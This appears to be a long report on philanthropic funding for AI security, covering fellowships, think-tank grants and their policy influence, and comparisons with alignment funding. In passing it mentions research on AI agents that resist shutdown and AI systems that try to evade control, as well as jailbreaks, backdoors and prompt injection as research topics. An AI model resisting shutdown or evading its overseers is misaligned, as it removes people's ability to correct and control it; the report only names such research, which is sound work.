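A critic of this recruitment could argue that AI safety organisations need people who can build and run computer systems more than they need people with "security" in their job title. A specialist can write a rule that every server must have the latest updates, but somebody has to install them without interrupting the organisation's work. A small organisation with a capable technology team and one security specialist would probably be safer than one with several security specialists and nobody else. Engineers often move between systems and security jobs, so a good systems engineer might not need to retrain.

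Chaver's list partly supports this view because it covers AI infrastructure engineers, including hardware specialists, as well as security engineers. Work on SL5 also requires both kinds of engineer, because a security specialist can't redesign a chip or a data centre's network alone.

The objection applies most strongly to general advice to leave other technical jobs and become a security specialist. It is weaker against the London bootcamp, which taught security to people who already built AI systems and might go on building them. It barely applies to the most difficult defences against states, which need people who know how an intelligence agency would attack, because ordinary experience running servers doesn't teach that.

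### Would they have entered the field anyway?

The programmes differ so much in length and purpose that their costs aren't directly comparable.

| Programme | Whom it takes | Length | Support | Cost per person | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISB, London, 2025 | People who know machine learning but are new to security | 4 weeks | All expenses | About $11,200 | Not public |
| AISB, Singapore, 2026 | Professionals with 5 or more years in security | 7 days | Course and accommodation | Not public | Not public |
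| Heron fellowship | Experienced security professionals | 4 months, part-time | $1,000 to $2,000 per stage | Not public | Not public |
| MATS, summer 2026 | Researchers and engineers in many subjects | 12 weeks, often extended | $15,000, computing power and living costs | More than $27,000 at full use | About 80% of all alumni in AI safety or security |
| Anthropic security fellowship | Technical people at any level | 4 months | $3,850 a week | About $65,000 in stipends | Over 80% of earlier fellows produced papers |
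| Navigators, 2026 | Senior specialists and founders | 6 months to 2 years | Current salary up to a cap | Depends on salary | None yet |

The more useful figure would be the cost of each additional person working in AI security. Suppose that a programme costs *C* and takes *n* people. Afterwards a share *p* of them work in the field, and a share *q* would have done so without it. The cost per additional worker is:

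*C* / (*n* × (*p* − *q*))

The London bootcamp's grant was $223,134 (*C*), and it had 20 participants (*n*). If 40% of participants entered the field and 30% would have entered anyway, the grant added two people at about $112,000 each. If only 10% would have entered anyway, it added six at about $37,000 each. These percentages are invented, and the cost per added person differs threefold between the two cases. The calculation also ignores any improvement in the work of people who would have entered anyway, which may have been the bootcamp's main benefit.

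Advice clearly changed somebody's plans in one case. A reader commented on Zabel and Muehlhauser's post that it had caused them to apply for a six-month internal rotation at Google as a security engineer, which was about to start. Another reader later asked how the change had gone but got no public answer. The first reader already worked in technology, and it is unclear whether they went on to protect AI.

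MATS's figure of 80% may overstate the program's effect, because people who apply for an AI safety fellowship usually want to work in the field already, and the best applicants might have found jobs without the fellowship. A fairer test would compare fellows with applicants who only just missed a place. AISB could make the same comparison for its Singapore course, because it assessed applicants through a form, a short exercise and an interview. But the course had about a dozen participants, so the results would be very uncertain unless several courses combined their records.

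Donors who fund senior people also have to consider what those recruits would otherwise be doing. A beginner who joins a bootcamp probably gives up little security work. Navigators, by contrast, seeks people with experience at leading AI companies, and Chaver considers security work inside those companies the most direct way to address the problems on the shortlist. If an engineer leaves a company's security team to plan a nonprofit, the company has to find a replacement in the same seller's market in which Open Philanthropy's effort failed in 2018. The nonprofit would have to achieve enough to make up for the company's loss of that engineer.

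## What did the money build in think tanks, and did it buy influence?

Open Philanthropy has recommended about $143 million for five policy think tanks besides RAND. Nearly all of it was for general support or for AI policy as a whole, and nobody has published how much went to research on protecting AI systems. Some of the people Open Philanthropy supported went on to advise Congress or work in the White House. Since 2023, journalists and a US senator have accused donors with ties to AI companies of shaping policy through such grants. There is good evidence that the people these donors funded had influence, but no public evidence that the donors told them what to recommend.

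### What each think tank received

| Think tank | From Open Philanthropy | Through SFF, 2024 to 2026 | Main stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | $101.9 million | None | Founding the centre; general support |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) | $15.4 million | $930,000 plus $300,000 in matching pledges | General support |
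| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | $13.7 million | None | AI policy and governance |
| Institute for Progress (IFP) | $11.6 million | None | General support |
| Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) | $976,000 | $2.3 million | AI safety policy; general support |

CSET began in January 2019 with a five-year, $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy. The funder's *Georgetown University* explains that it wanted policymakers to have good technical advice before they faced major decisions about AI. Open Philanthropy thought national security officials too often confused being ahead in technology with being safe, a view also expressed in a CNAS report whose outreach it had funded.

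Under the founding grant, CSET could choose its own research. Jason Matheny, now RAND's president, assembled a staff that included Ben Buchanan, a specialist in cybersecurity and statecraft who later directed CSET's CyberAI project. In 2022, the project received $3 million from a different donor, according to the Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University*. The project studied weaknesses in AI systems used for cybersecurity, which bears on AI security. It also studied how AI changes hacking and how countries compete, which is mostly unrelated to AI security.

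Open Philanthropy published its doubts about CSET along with its reasons. It worried that the centre might attract regulation too early and do harm. It also wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. Matheny joined the White House in March 2021, but that August the funder recommended another $38.9 million. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* describes this as general support, particularly for work on security and AI. CSET puts the figure at $42 million and expected the money to last through 2025.

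CNAS first received small project grants, then larger ones. Open Philanthropy paid $116,744 in October 2020 for Paul Scharre's work on AI and security, and $101,187 for a working group on military AI. Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security* records $5.1 million over three years from July 2022, and Good Ventures lists a later three-year grant of $8.3 million. Coefficient Giving credits CNAS with research on enforcing rules through AI chips, which belongs in the broad count.

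IAPS grew even faster. It received $3.0 million in January 2024, according to Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, then $828,049 that April and $11.5 million over two years in April 2025. Good Ventures lists IAPS's subjects as AI policy and standards, international governance, and compute governance (rules about computing power). A standards researcher there might work on protecting model weights, but Good Ventures doesn't say so in the grant entries.

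FAI received the least from Open Philanthropy, yet its survey of security standards for AI data centres is directly about protecting AI systems. The size of a general grant is therefore a poor guide to how much security research it funds. It is also hard to show that officials used the survey. NIST published its own analysis of threats to AI data centres in July 2026, but it may have done so without drawing on FAI's work.

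### From a grant to a national plan

IFP offers a chance to trace grant money to a specific proposal. *16 Concrete, Ambitious AI Project Proposals for Science and Security* (alejoacelas, 2025) reported that IFP published a collection of essays in August 2025 by guest authors, including Sella Nevo. One of the essays was the proposal for a national sprint towards SL5.

Open Philanthropy's *Institute for Progress* records $2.2 million to the institute (IFP) over eighteen months from October 2021. Open Philanthropy also reports three more grants totalling $9.3 million over three years, which were probably still supporting IFP when the essay appeared. But the money came from Open Philanthropy's work on innovation policy, so a search of its AI grants would miss it. EA Forum's *Institute for Progress* also lists funding from the Collison brothers, who founded the payments company Stripe, and $480,000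 from the Future Fund.

The essay names no funder. Open Philanthropy very likely helped fund the organisation that published it, and probably helped support the research behind it through gifts to RAND, since Nevo co-wrote RAND's report on model weights. Neither link shows that anyone gave money for the essay itself.

In the essay, the Institute for Progress proposes that the White House coordinate the work over two to three years. Federal agencies would first study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible, then build small pilot sites that could run finished models but not train new ones. Full-scale sites would follow, owned by the government and run with private partners, much like the Energy Department's national laboratories. Every quarter, the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems with real techniques, including break-ins and previously unknown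 software flaws.

The full-scale sites would cost tens of billions of dollars, thousands of times what Open Philanthropy gave IFP. The essay argues for public spending partly because a company that pays for strong security when its competitors don't will fall behind them. It also gives the example of a hidden flaw that a hostile state plants for use in a war, which costs the company nothing in peacetime. Donors who accept this argument can get far more security per dollar by persuading a government to act, if they succeed, than by paying for security themselves.

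Nevo's essay is an unlikely source for NIST's 2026 draft. The draft grew out of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which was published in July 2025, before the essay collection. Nevo's ideas may have reached officials earlier through RAND, whose report was already a year old when the plan came out. The draft's recommendations are also basic and ask for much less than building an SL5 site.

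### Paying for people inside government

Open Philanthropy also paid for people with technical knowledge to work in policy. Its 2022 fellowship cost $2,869,940 for 15 fellows, or about $191,000 each, including grants to some host organisations and the cost of running the programme. Ten fellows went to think tanks and other nonprofits. Two worked in the Senate, and three went to the Defense Department, the Department of Health and Human Services, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

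The CISA placement was probably the most relevant to protecting AI systems, because the agency helps defend American computer networks. But the programme covered AI and biosecurity policy generally, and several hosts, such as the Center for Health Security, had little to do with computer security, so none of the money clearly fits the narrow count.

The nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service took over the fellowship. Its fellows spend one or two years with a congressional office, government department or think tank, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. It also reports nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

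Some fellows worked on chip governance, specifically export controls on advanced chips. One supported such controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another studied them at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. A third fellow worked for Senator Jim Banks, who introduced a bill to give American customers priority for top chips. Senators later added the bill to their version of the annual defence bill. Banks's office didn't answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with it, so the only known link between the fellow and the bill is that the fellow worked in his office.

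Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, says the programme doesn't pursue particular policies or choose fellows for their beliefs about AI risk. A person close to Horizon told the Examiner that fellows hold a wide range of views and that some are sceptical of export controls. But according to an early description, the programme sought candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it also valued "ideological diversity" and didn't expect fellows to hold any particular worldview. Even without a test of belief, the programme probably attracted people who were already interested in catastrophic risk.

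### The accusations of 2023

The main public criticism began with Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published in October 2023. Brendan Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, and was also funding RAND, CSET and CNAS. All three senators leading on AI legislation under Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

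Critics told Bordelon that this network drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as bias and misinformation. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought Congress might act on AI only once. If so, time spent on speculative dangers would leave less time for present ones. RAND's spokesperson replied that analysts can discuss both.

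This criticism is weaker against AI security than against much other work on catastrophic risk, because people who doubt that AI will ever threaten humanity can still want data centres to be secure. Attackers already steal valuable files from companies, and a company that protects its model weights better can also protect its users' data better.

The more serious charge was that Open Philanthropy's ties to AI companies gave it a conflict of interest. Politico documented several of them:

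- Dustin Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021.
- Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.
- Luke Muehlhauser, who had investigated the CSET grant for Open Philanthropy, sat on Anthropic's board.
- Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.
- Matheny became a member of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023, while running RAND.

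Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, denied that "pecuniary interests" motivated the organisation. He said that the OpenAI grant bought no shares and that Muehlhauser had no financial stake in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any return from the Anthropic investment into philanthropy. RAND said it had reviewed Matheny's role as a trustee and called him "financially disinterested".

These replies deal with motives, but a conflict of interest can exist even if everyone behaves well. A judge who owns shares in a company should not hear its case, however honest the judge is. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that congressional fellows should not work on any subject where their funder has policy interests. That rule would be hard to work under, because an AI expert paid by an AI funder could do almost no work on AI. David Skaggs, a former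 chair of the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for full disclosure of who pays, which would be easier to apply.

The critics' main example was a proposal to require companies to have a licence to develop advanced AI. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, expected licensing to favour large companies, because few others could meet the requirements. Levine argued that rules aimed only at the most powerful models would burden rich companies and spare small ones. OpenAI's chief executive had urged Congress to adopt licensing, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it in June 2023 because it looked "like picking winners". Researchers at RAND who argued for licences therefore disagreed with a founder of the company whose interests they supposedly served.

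There was some secrecy about the licensing work. In April 2023, the RAND researcher Jeff Alstott shared a detailed proposal with, by Alstott's account, about 40 congressional staff of both parties. Alstott asked recipients of an email about it to keep the document off the public internet. RAND said this was because it wasn't final. The fellowships were more open. Open Philanthropy had said on its website that fellows would help with "drafting legislation", although Lazzaro (2023), writing for Fortune, called its influence covert.

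### RAND and the executive order

The best-documented case of influence on policy is President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. It is also the case closest to AI security, because the order required companies developing the most powerful models to tell the government how they protected their weights. That December, Bordelon reported that RAND had played a large part in drafting the order. Politico's newsletter on the report, *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023), adds that RAND faced growing concern among its own staff.

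In September 2024, Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, cited Bordelon's finding that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for the order's fourth section, which contained the reporting rules. In the same letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), Cruz added that the order included all six recommendations from Alstott's testimony to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023, the month before Biden signed it. A RAND spokesperson had described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND also defended such work as part of its normal job of doing and sharing research, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023).

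Both sides agree that RAND helped, but they disagree about how much it wrote. Matheny told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and a forthcoming White House action. It is much less clear how much of this influence came from Open Philanthropy's money. Matheny and Alstott had worked in the Biden White House before RAND received its first AI gift in April 2023, so they already knew the officials they were advising. The gifts may have paid for the staff who used these contacts to produce usable drafts.

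Cruz's letter is less reliable about the donors. It calls Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", but most of its money came from Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The letter also ties the order to a separate allegation about government censorship of social media. The influence didn't last, because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Did donors choose the policy or the people?

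The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) later made a similar case about export controls. Records the newspaper obtained show that Matheny brought Buchanan from CSET to the White House to help with AI policy. Buchanan became a leading architect of the limits on selling advanced chips to China. In 2025, Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep such controls.

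Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary during this time, but the federal government reimbursed the university every month. Buchanan says he followed all ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. Anthropic's letter came after Buchanan had left government, and many people with no connection to Anthropic supported the controls on national security grounds. The shared position is therefore weak evidence that the company or its investors had asked for the controls.

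The Examiner allows that donors often support people who already agree with them. This is probably the best description of what happened, but the concern remains. If a donor pays for ten researchers who think stolen weights are a grave danger and nobody pays for ten who think open models are safer, officials will hear one view much more often, even if every researcher is sincere and independent. CSET's founding plan openly included preparing people for "key roles within the policy community". Donors wanted this kind of influence and got it to a considerable extent.

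In 2025, Moskovitz transferred a stake in Anthropic worth about $500 million to charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He can no longer profit from it personally, but the charity can give away more if Anthropic's value rises. The issue may grow. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of AI safety funding depends on two stock market listings. The press also continues to make the same kind of accusation, as Crozier (2026) did in September in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*.

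AI companies also seek influence directly, and on a larger scale. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections. That is more than Open Philanthropy's grants to all five think tanks over several years. Election money and research grants work differently, so the comparison is weak evidence of which changed more policy. Political donations are still a more obvious way for a company to seek favourable rules than a think tank paper on data centre security.

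### Why policy groups want more than one donor

Coefficient Giving agrees with its critics that policy groups should not depend on one source of money. It thinks the source of funding matters more for policy groups than for charities that deliver services, because it affects whom a group can persuade. For example, a conservative group benefits from having visibly conservative donors, and a group working on European policy benefits from having European donors. Many of Coefficient Giving's main grantees want less than half of their income to come from any single funder, such as Good Ventures.

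When a think tank caps the share of its income that comes from Good Ventures, other donors' money becomes more valuable. If the cap is half and the think tank has raised $3 million elsewhere, it can take up to $3 million from Good Ventures. If another donor then gives $1 million, the limit rises to $4 million, so that gift can bring in another $1 million from Good Ventures. The arithmetic is sound, though Coefficient Giving has an interest in this argument because it was asking wealthy people to give.

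CSET was far from such a balance. Its spokesperson said in 2023 that Open Philanthropy was still its largest donor, though the centre kept "complete and independent discretion" over its research. FAI has moved further from Open Philanthropy, at least formally. Good Ventures' *Foundation for American Innovation* records a final "exit grant" of $423,500 in July 2024, after $552,500 the year before. Coefficient Giving later wrote that some conservative groups might not suit Good Ventures. FAI, a right-leaning think tank, fits that description, though Coefficient Giving didn't name it.

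The Survival and Flourishing Fund has since become a larger supporter of FAI. In 2026, it recommended $254,000 from Jaan Tallinn and $785,000 from Moskovitz, who was also the source of the funding that ended in 2024. Different assessors chose the grant, so the decision was partly independent, but most of the money still came from the same person. Similarly, Coefficient Giving advises more than 20 other donors, so a think tank could list several names on its funding page and still depend on one adviser's opinion.

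The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation could provide more independent support. After funding cybersecurity policy for a decade, it announced the Emerging Technology and Security Initiative in July 2026. It aims to give $100 million through 2031 for work on AI, biotechnology and quantum computing (Hewlett Foundation, 2026). In February 2026, it had announced $10 million in exploratory grants to recipients including Stanford's Hoover Institution and Vanderbilt University's Institute of National Security, and planned another $10 million for the rest of the year.

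Very little of the initiative's stated scope concerns AI security. One priority is to protect power grids, water systems, hospitals and the information ecosystem from AI-enabled threats, which is general cyber defence. Another is to help governments develop rules for new technologies. The third, reducing the security risks of AI and other fast-moving technologies, could include theft of model weights, but the announcement doesn't mention weights, and Hewlett plans to begin with biotechnology and quantum computing. Unless later grants are more specific, none of the $100 million belongs in the narrow count.

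## How do the sums compare with alignment funding?

Alignment research receives more philanthropic money than the protection of AI systems does. The exact difference is unknown because no funder publishes a total for security. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round, assessors recommended about three times as much for alignment research as for security. The gap at Coefficient Giving is probably wider. In 2026, it approved $160 million for a single alignment organisation, five times its total AI gifts to RAND between 2023 and 2025.

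Funders often report security and alignment together. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives one yearly figure for technical safety, security and building up the field. Much of the giving is general support, which the recipient can spend on either. The public lists are also incomplete. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, the organisation directed over $200 million that year from donors other than Good Ventures, across all its causes, and a search of Good Ventures' grants could miss this money. Comparing the two fields therefore requires going through individual grants and deciding what each one was for.

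### A worked example: SFF's 2026 main round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to distribute $63.64 million in connection with this round. The 115 grants in its table add up to $63.135 million, about $505,000 less. Advances, known as speculation grants, probably explain the difference, since an applicant may have received a larger advance than the assessors finally recommended. The *AI safety funder bulletin* also describes a recommendation that the fund withdrew after paying an advance. The 2025 round had a similar gap. Assessors recommended $34.33 million, while the fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) puts the sum to be distributed at $34.92 million.

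Four recipients work mainly on protecting AI systems or the chips they run on: Security Level 5, TamperSec, Trustless TEE and Ulyssean. The table adds Atlas Computing, which develops formal verification tools, and then Oath Technologies, whose work is unknown.

| Recipients counted | Sum | Share of $63.64 million |
|---|---|---|
| Security Level 5, TamperSec, Trustless TEE, Ulyssean | $2,549,000 | 4.0% |
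| The same four and Atlas Computing | $5,325,000 | 8.4% |
| The same five and Oath Technologies | $8,300,000 | 13.0% |

Trustless TEE accounts for 46% of the first sum, although its project was originally intended for blockchain applications. Without it, that sum's share of the listed total falls to 2.2%. The listed total includes about $9.0 million in matching pledges, which Tallinn will owe only if the recipients raise money elsewhere. None of the six recipients in the table has such a pledge, so leaving the pledges out of the total raises the three shares to 4.7%, 9.8% and 15.3%.

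Whether Moskovitz or Tallinn gave the larger share of his money to security depends mostly on how one classifies the two grants to Atlas and Oath. The four security recipients got 6.2% of Moskovitz's money and 2.2% of Tallinn's. Including Atlas and Oath raises the shares to 9.6% for Moskovitz and 16.2% for Tallinn.

Counting alignment research by the same rule excludes training programmes, policy groups and general AI safety events. That leaves twelve recipients whose main work appears to be technical alignment research or direct support for it, such as a journal.

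| Recipient | Outright | Matching pledge |
|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Foundation | $1,570,000 | $277,000 |
| Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group | $1,352,000 | $228,000 |
| Dovetail | $1,019,000 | None |
| FAR.AI | $778,000 | $97,000 |
| Simplex | $647,000 | None |
| Timaeus | $513,000 | $316,000 |
| Eisenstat Research Program | $500,000 | None |
| Apollo Research | $315,000 | None |
| Agent Foundations Field Network | $203,000 | None |
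| The Alignment Journal | $170,000 | None |
| Softmax | $90,000 | None |
| Groundless Alignment | $16,000 | None |
| **Total** | **$7,173,000** | **$918,000** |

The total of $8.09 million is 12.7% of the round and 3.2 times the sum for the four security recipients. Without the matching pledges, the ratio is 2.8. Some of these choices are debatable because, for example, Apollo's grant also covers governance work.

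A broader count lowers the ratio of alignment to security funding to about two to one. On the security side, it adds Atlas, James Payor's research, Stanford's verification project, Authensor and the two standards and cybersecurity collaborations, for a total of $5.8 million. On the alignment side, it adds METR's tests and four training or research-community programmes, for a total of $11.8 million. Palisade Research, which received $1,842,000, could go on either side because it studies both how AI agents hack and how they resist being shut down. The ratio is 1.5 if Palisade is counted as security and 2.3 if it is counted as alignment.

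The two narrow counts together cover only about a sixth of the round. The rest went to policy, journalism, forecasting and other subjects, including some outside AI, such as longevity research. The forum post *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* put AI's share of the previous year's money at 86%. It assigned each of 89 recipients to one or two causes based on their websites, which involves the same kind of judgement as the counts here.

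A single round is also weak evidence of a trend. The 2024 FlexHEG round totaled $4.1 million, about a tenth of the $41 million the fund reports for that year, if that figure includes the round. In 2025, the share was about 0.5% if Ulyssean's $186,000 was the only grant that fits the narrow count.

### Coefficient Giving's grants

Coefficient Giving's database is harder to use because it omits some of the largest grants. On 1 November 2026, the *AI safety funder bulletin* found 75 grants for 2026 in the organisation's main AI fund, worth $240.6 million. Three grants that Coefficient Giving had announced elsewhere were missing:

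- $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will do alignment research
- more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they try to evade it
- $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

These three total at least $240 million, about as much as all 75 listed grants combined, and all are for AI safety research or for recruiting people to do it. Security's share, if calculated from the database alone, would therefore look roughly twice as large as it is, at least for that fund.

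The table covers 43 grants from the first half of 2025 that Open Philanthropy, as it was then called, filed under AI risk and that have published amounts. The first batch comes from Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* and the other two from Good Ventures' *Grants Database*. The last column includes grants whose title or recipient is clearly about alignment or closely related technical safety research.

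| Batch | Grants | Total | Narrow security | Projects added by the broad count | Alignment and technical safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 23 | $27.0 million | None | $0.9 million | $2.2 million |
| May 2025 | 7 | $9.5 million | None | None | $5.9 million |
| June 2025 | 13 | $29.2 million | $0.2 million | $14.3 million | $0.9 million |
| **All three** | **43** | **$65.7 million** | **$0.2 million** | **$15.2 million** | **$9.0 million** |

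The narrow column consists of Conjecture's bootcamp and $20,000 for ETH Zurich to study prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. By that count, alignment and technical safety research received 37 times as much as security. The broad count adds OpenMined's $10.9 million and a $3.4 million test of AI hacking ability at Berkeley, and makes security look larger than alignment. That comparison understates alignment's share because it sets a broad count of security against a narrow count of alignment, but it does show how much a single large grant can change the result.

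The totals include two large grants to think tanks that cover many subjects, $8.3 million for the AI Security and Stability Program at CNAS and $2.5 million for RAND, but the three category columns leave them out. The table omits grants from the second half of the year. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy gave the Institute for Security and Technology $240,597 for work on export controls for AI chips, so that grant belongs in the broad count. The institute started the SL5 Task Force soon afterwards, but the grant isn't evidence that Open Philanthropy paid for the SL5 standard.

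The few published details for 2024 show the same problem. One list from Open Philanthropy includes $2.4 million for alignment projects at FAR.AI, $2.1 million for a test of AI hacking ability at New York University, and a $2.5 million gift to RAND. The first is plainly alignment funding, and the second belongs in the broad security count. The third could include money for protecting model weights, but the entry doesn't show whether it does.

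### Two calls for proposals

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered roughly $40 million over five months, with more available if there were enough good applications. None of its 21 research areas was about preventing the theft of model weights.

Some of the 21 areas are closely related to security. One covers jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do things its developers tried to prevent. Another covers backdoors, which are hidden behaviours planted in a model. An attacker could use either, but Open Philanthropy mainly wanted researchers to use them to test whether safety methods work. A backdoor experiment might also help a company detect tampering.

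Coefficient Giving placed the protection of model weights under governance instead. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, covered six subject areas. One was technical governance, with examples that included cybersecurity for model weights and security standards for AI developers. Elsewhere, the request mentioned rewards for people who find security flaws in AI systems. Coefficient Giving set no budget for any of these. It typically preferred to start with $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, so a small security project could have qualified.

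An applicant with a good plan for protecting model weights could therefore have applied under an existing call for proposals, but alignment researchers had a dedicated call with its own budget. Coefficient Giving reports $168 million for technical safety, security and building the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects more than $1 billion in 2026. These totals may omit some security projects if it counts those funded through governance as policy.

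Security's share is small even on a generous estimate. RAND received three gifts totaling $13.5 million in 2024. That equals 8% of that year's $168 million, but RAND didn't spend all of it on protecting AI systems. For 2025, all the security projects in the table, narrow and broad, equal 4.4% of $351 million, or 7.5% with the CNAS and RAND grants counted in full. Grants from the second half of the year could raise that figure.

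### The comparison with climate philanthropy

In 2025, Coefficient Giving estimated that donors gave about $9 billion to $15 billion to reduce climate risk in 2023, roughly 20 times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That ratio implies that AI safety and security received about $450 million to $750 million.

That looks high compared with the figures individual funders have published. Coefficient Giving's total for 2024 was $168 million, and SFF's was $41 million. Longview gave less than about $30 million, since a staff member said its 2025 total of over $60 million was more than double the year before. These add up to at most about $240 million. Policy grants that Coefficient Giving left out of its $168 million, and donors such as Macroscopic and Schmidt Sciences, would account for some of the difference. If the true figure were $240 million, climate philanthropy would have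 been about 38 to 63 times as large, which would strengthen Coefficient Giving's argument that AI safety needs more donors.

The estimate treats AI safety and security as one field, so it doesn't show how much went to each. Applying SFF's 4% to the estimate would give $18 million to $30 million for security, but one fund's choices in 2026 are a poor guide to all donors in 2024.

The number of people in the field is a separate check on these sums. Chaver estimates that the equivalent of 40 to 60 full-time people work on five security problems. At the $464,000 per person that AVERI planned to spend each year, they would cost about $19 million to $28 million a year. Some of them work for companies or governments, so philanthropists probably pay only part of this. The estimate is very rough, but it suggests that donors could not have spent hundreds of millions of dollars a year on these problems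 without first bringing many more people into the field.

### New money in 2026

The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that the funders it covers gave about $570 million to AI safety in 2025 and will give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Both totals include some money twice. Much of the 2026 total is also a forecast, and funders often haven't said what the money is for.

| Funder | Expected in 2026 | What the public record shows | Part meant for protecting AI systems |
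|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion | $352 million committed in August alone | No separate sum |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | Over $130 million in grants nearing completion in June; no list by November | Not stated |
| Macroscopic | Up to $100 million | No yearly list | Not stated |
| Astralis Foundation | About $100 million | More than $60 million mobilised by August | Not stated |
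| Lightcone Commons | $45 million | No results published by November | Not stated |

The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is the compiler's estimate. According to an earlier edition of the bulletin, the estimate is based on the announced grants and the foundation's plan to give away $1 billion across all causes. The foundation's programme on AI resilience covers biological threats, cyber-resilience, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. Cyber-resilience may mainly mean general cyber defence. In September 2026, the foundation briefly advertised for a director of formal methods, the field that includes formal verification, which suggests some interest in work that the broad count would cover.

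Astralis says it wants advanced AI to be "secure and beneficial". Its named grantees work on European AI law, AI safety in Singapore and international governance, so it doesn't seem to use "secure" to mean protected against intruders. Lightcone Commons, which runs a grant process much like SFF's, gets much of its money from Tallinn and Moskovitz, so it mainly adds new evaluators rather than new donors.

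People who have grown rich from Anthropic may become a much larger source of funding. Coefficient Giving is planning for a possible wave of new donations but says it is unclear how much will arrive or when. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* announces a fund that is also betting on such a wave, with about $1 million to start. Anthropic's shares will be easier to turn into grants after a stock market listing. Moskovitz has already set aside a stake worth about $500 million for charity, but no public commitment reserves any of this wealth for protecting AI systems.

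Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures now also invest in some for-profit AI and biosecurity companies. If some of these companies sell AI security products, a count of grants would miss that support. The two funders normally give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation to keep their policy funding independent of any financial interest. The charity says Coefficient Giving expects these investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027.

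Greater awareness of hacking doesn't necessarily lead donors to fund protection against it. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) opens by describing how Anthropic's Claude Mythos can break into computer networks, but none of the five grants it then describes was for securing AI systems. The grants, worth about $1.16 million, went to tests of AI manipulation, a common format for test results, and the coordination and defence of AI governance.

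### Would companies pay for security anyway?

It could be reasonable for donors to give security only a small share of their funding, because AI companies have commercial reasons to protect weights that cost them hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and they can afford to spend far more than donors can. The leading companies don't publish what they spend on this, so nobody can add it to the philanthropic total. If they spend much more on security than donors spend on alignment, comparing only charitable grants would give a misleading picture of which field is short of money.

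The same argument applies to alignment, though. Companies want models that follow instructions, and they employ their own alignment researchers. The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. AI companies also helped pay for the AI Safety Fund, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* says the remaining money will support both safety and security. Anyone arguing for giving less to security therefore needs evidence that companies neglect it less than they neglect alignment.

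A simple calculation shows why companies might neglect security. Suppose that a precaution costs *c* and lowers the chance of theft by *d*. A theft would cost the company *L* and the rest of the world *H*. The company gains from the precaution if:

*d* × *L* > *c*

Society as a whole gains if:

*d* × (*L* + *H*) > *c*

Suppose a precaution costs $50 million and lowers the chance of theft by 5 percentage points, and that a theft would cost the company $500 million and the public another $2 billion. The company won't buy the precaution because it is worth only $25 million to the company, even though it is worth $125 million to the company and the public combined. These numbers are invented, but a precaution is worth less to the company than to society whenever much of the harm falls on outsiders.

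The gap is probably widest for theft by states. A criminal who sells a stolen model could take away the company's customers. An intelligence agency that uses the model in secret might lose the company very little business, even if the public consequences were severe. Defences against such an agency are the protection donors most want, but they are also the most expensive, so companies have the least commercial reason to buy them.

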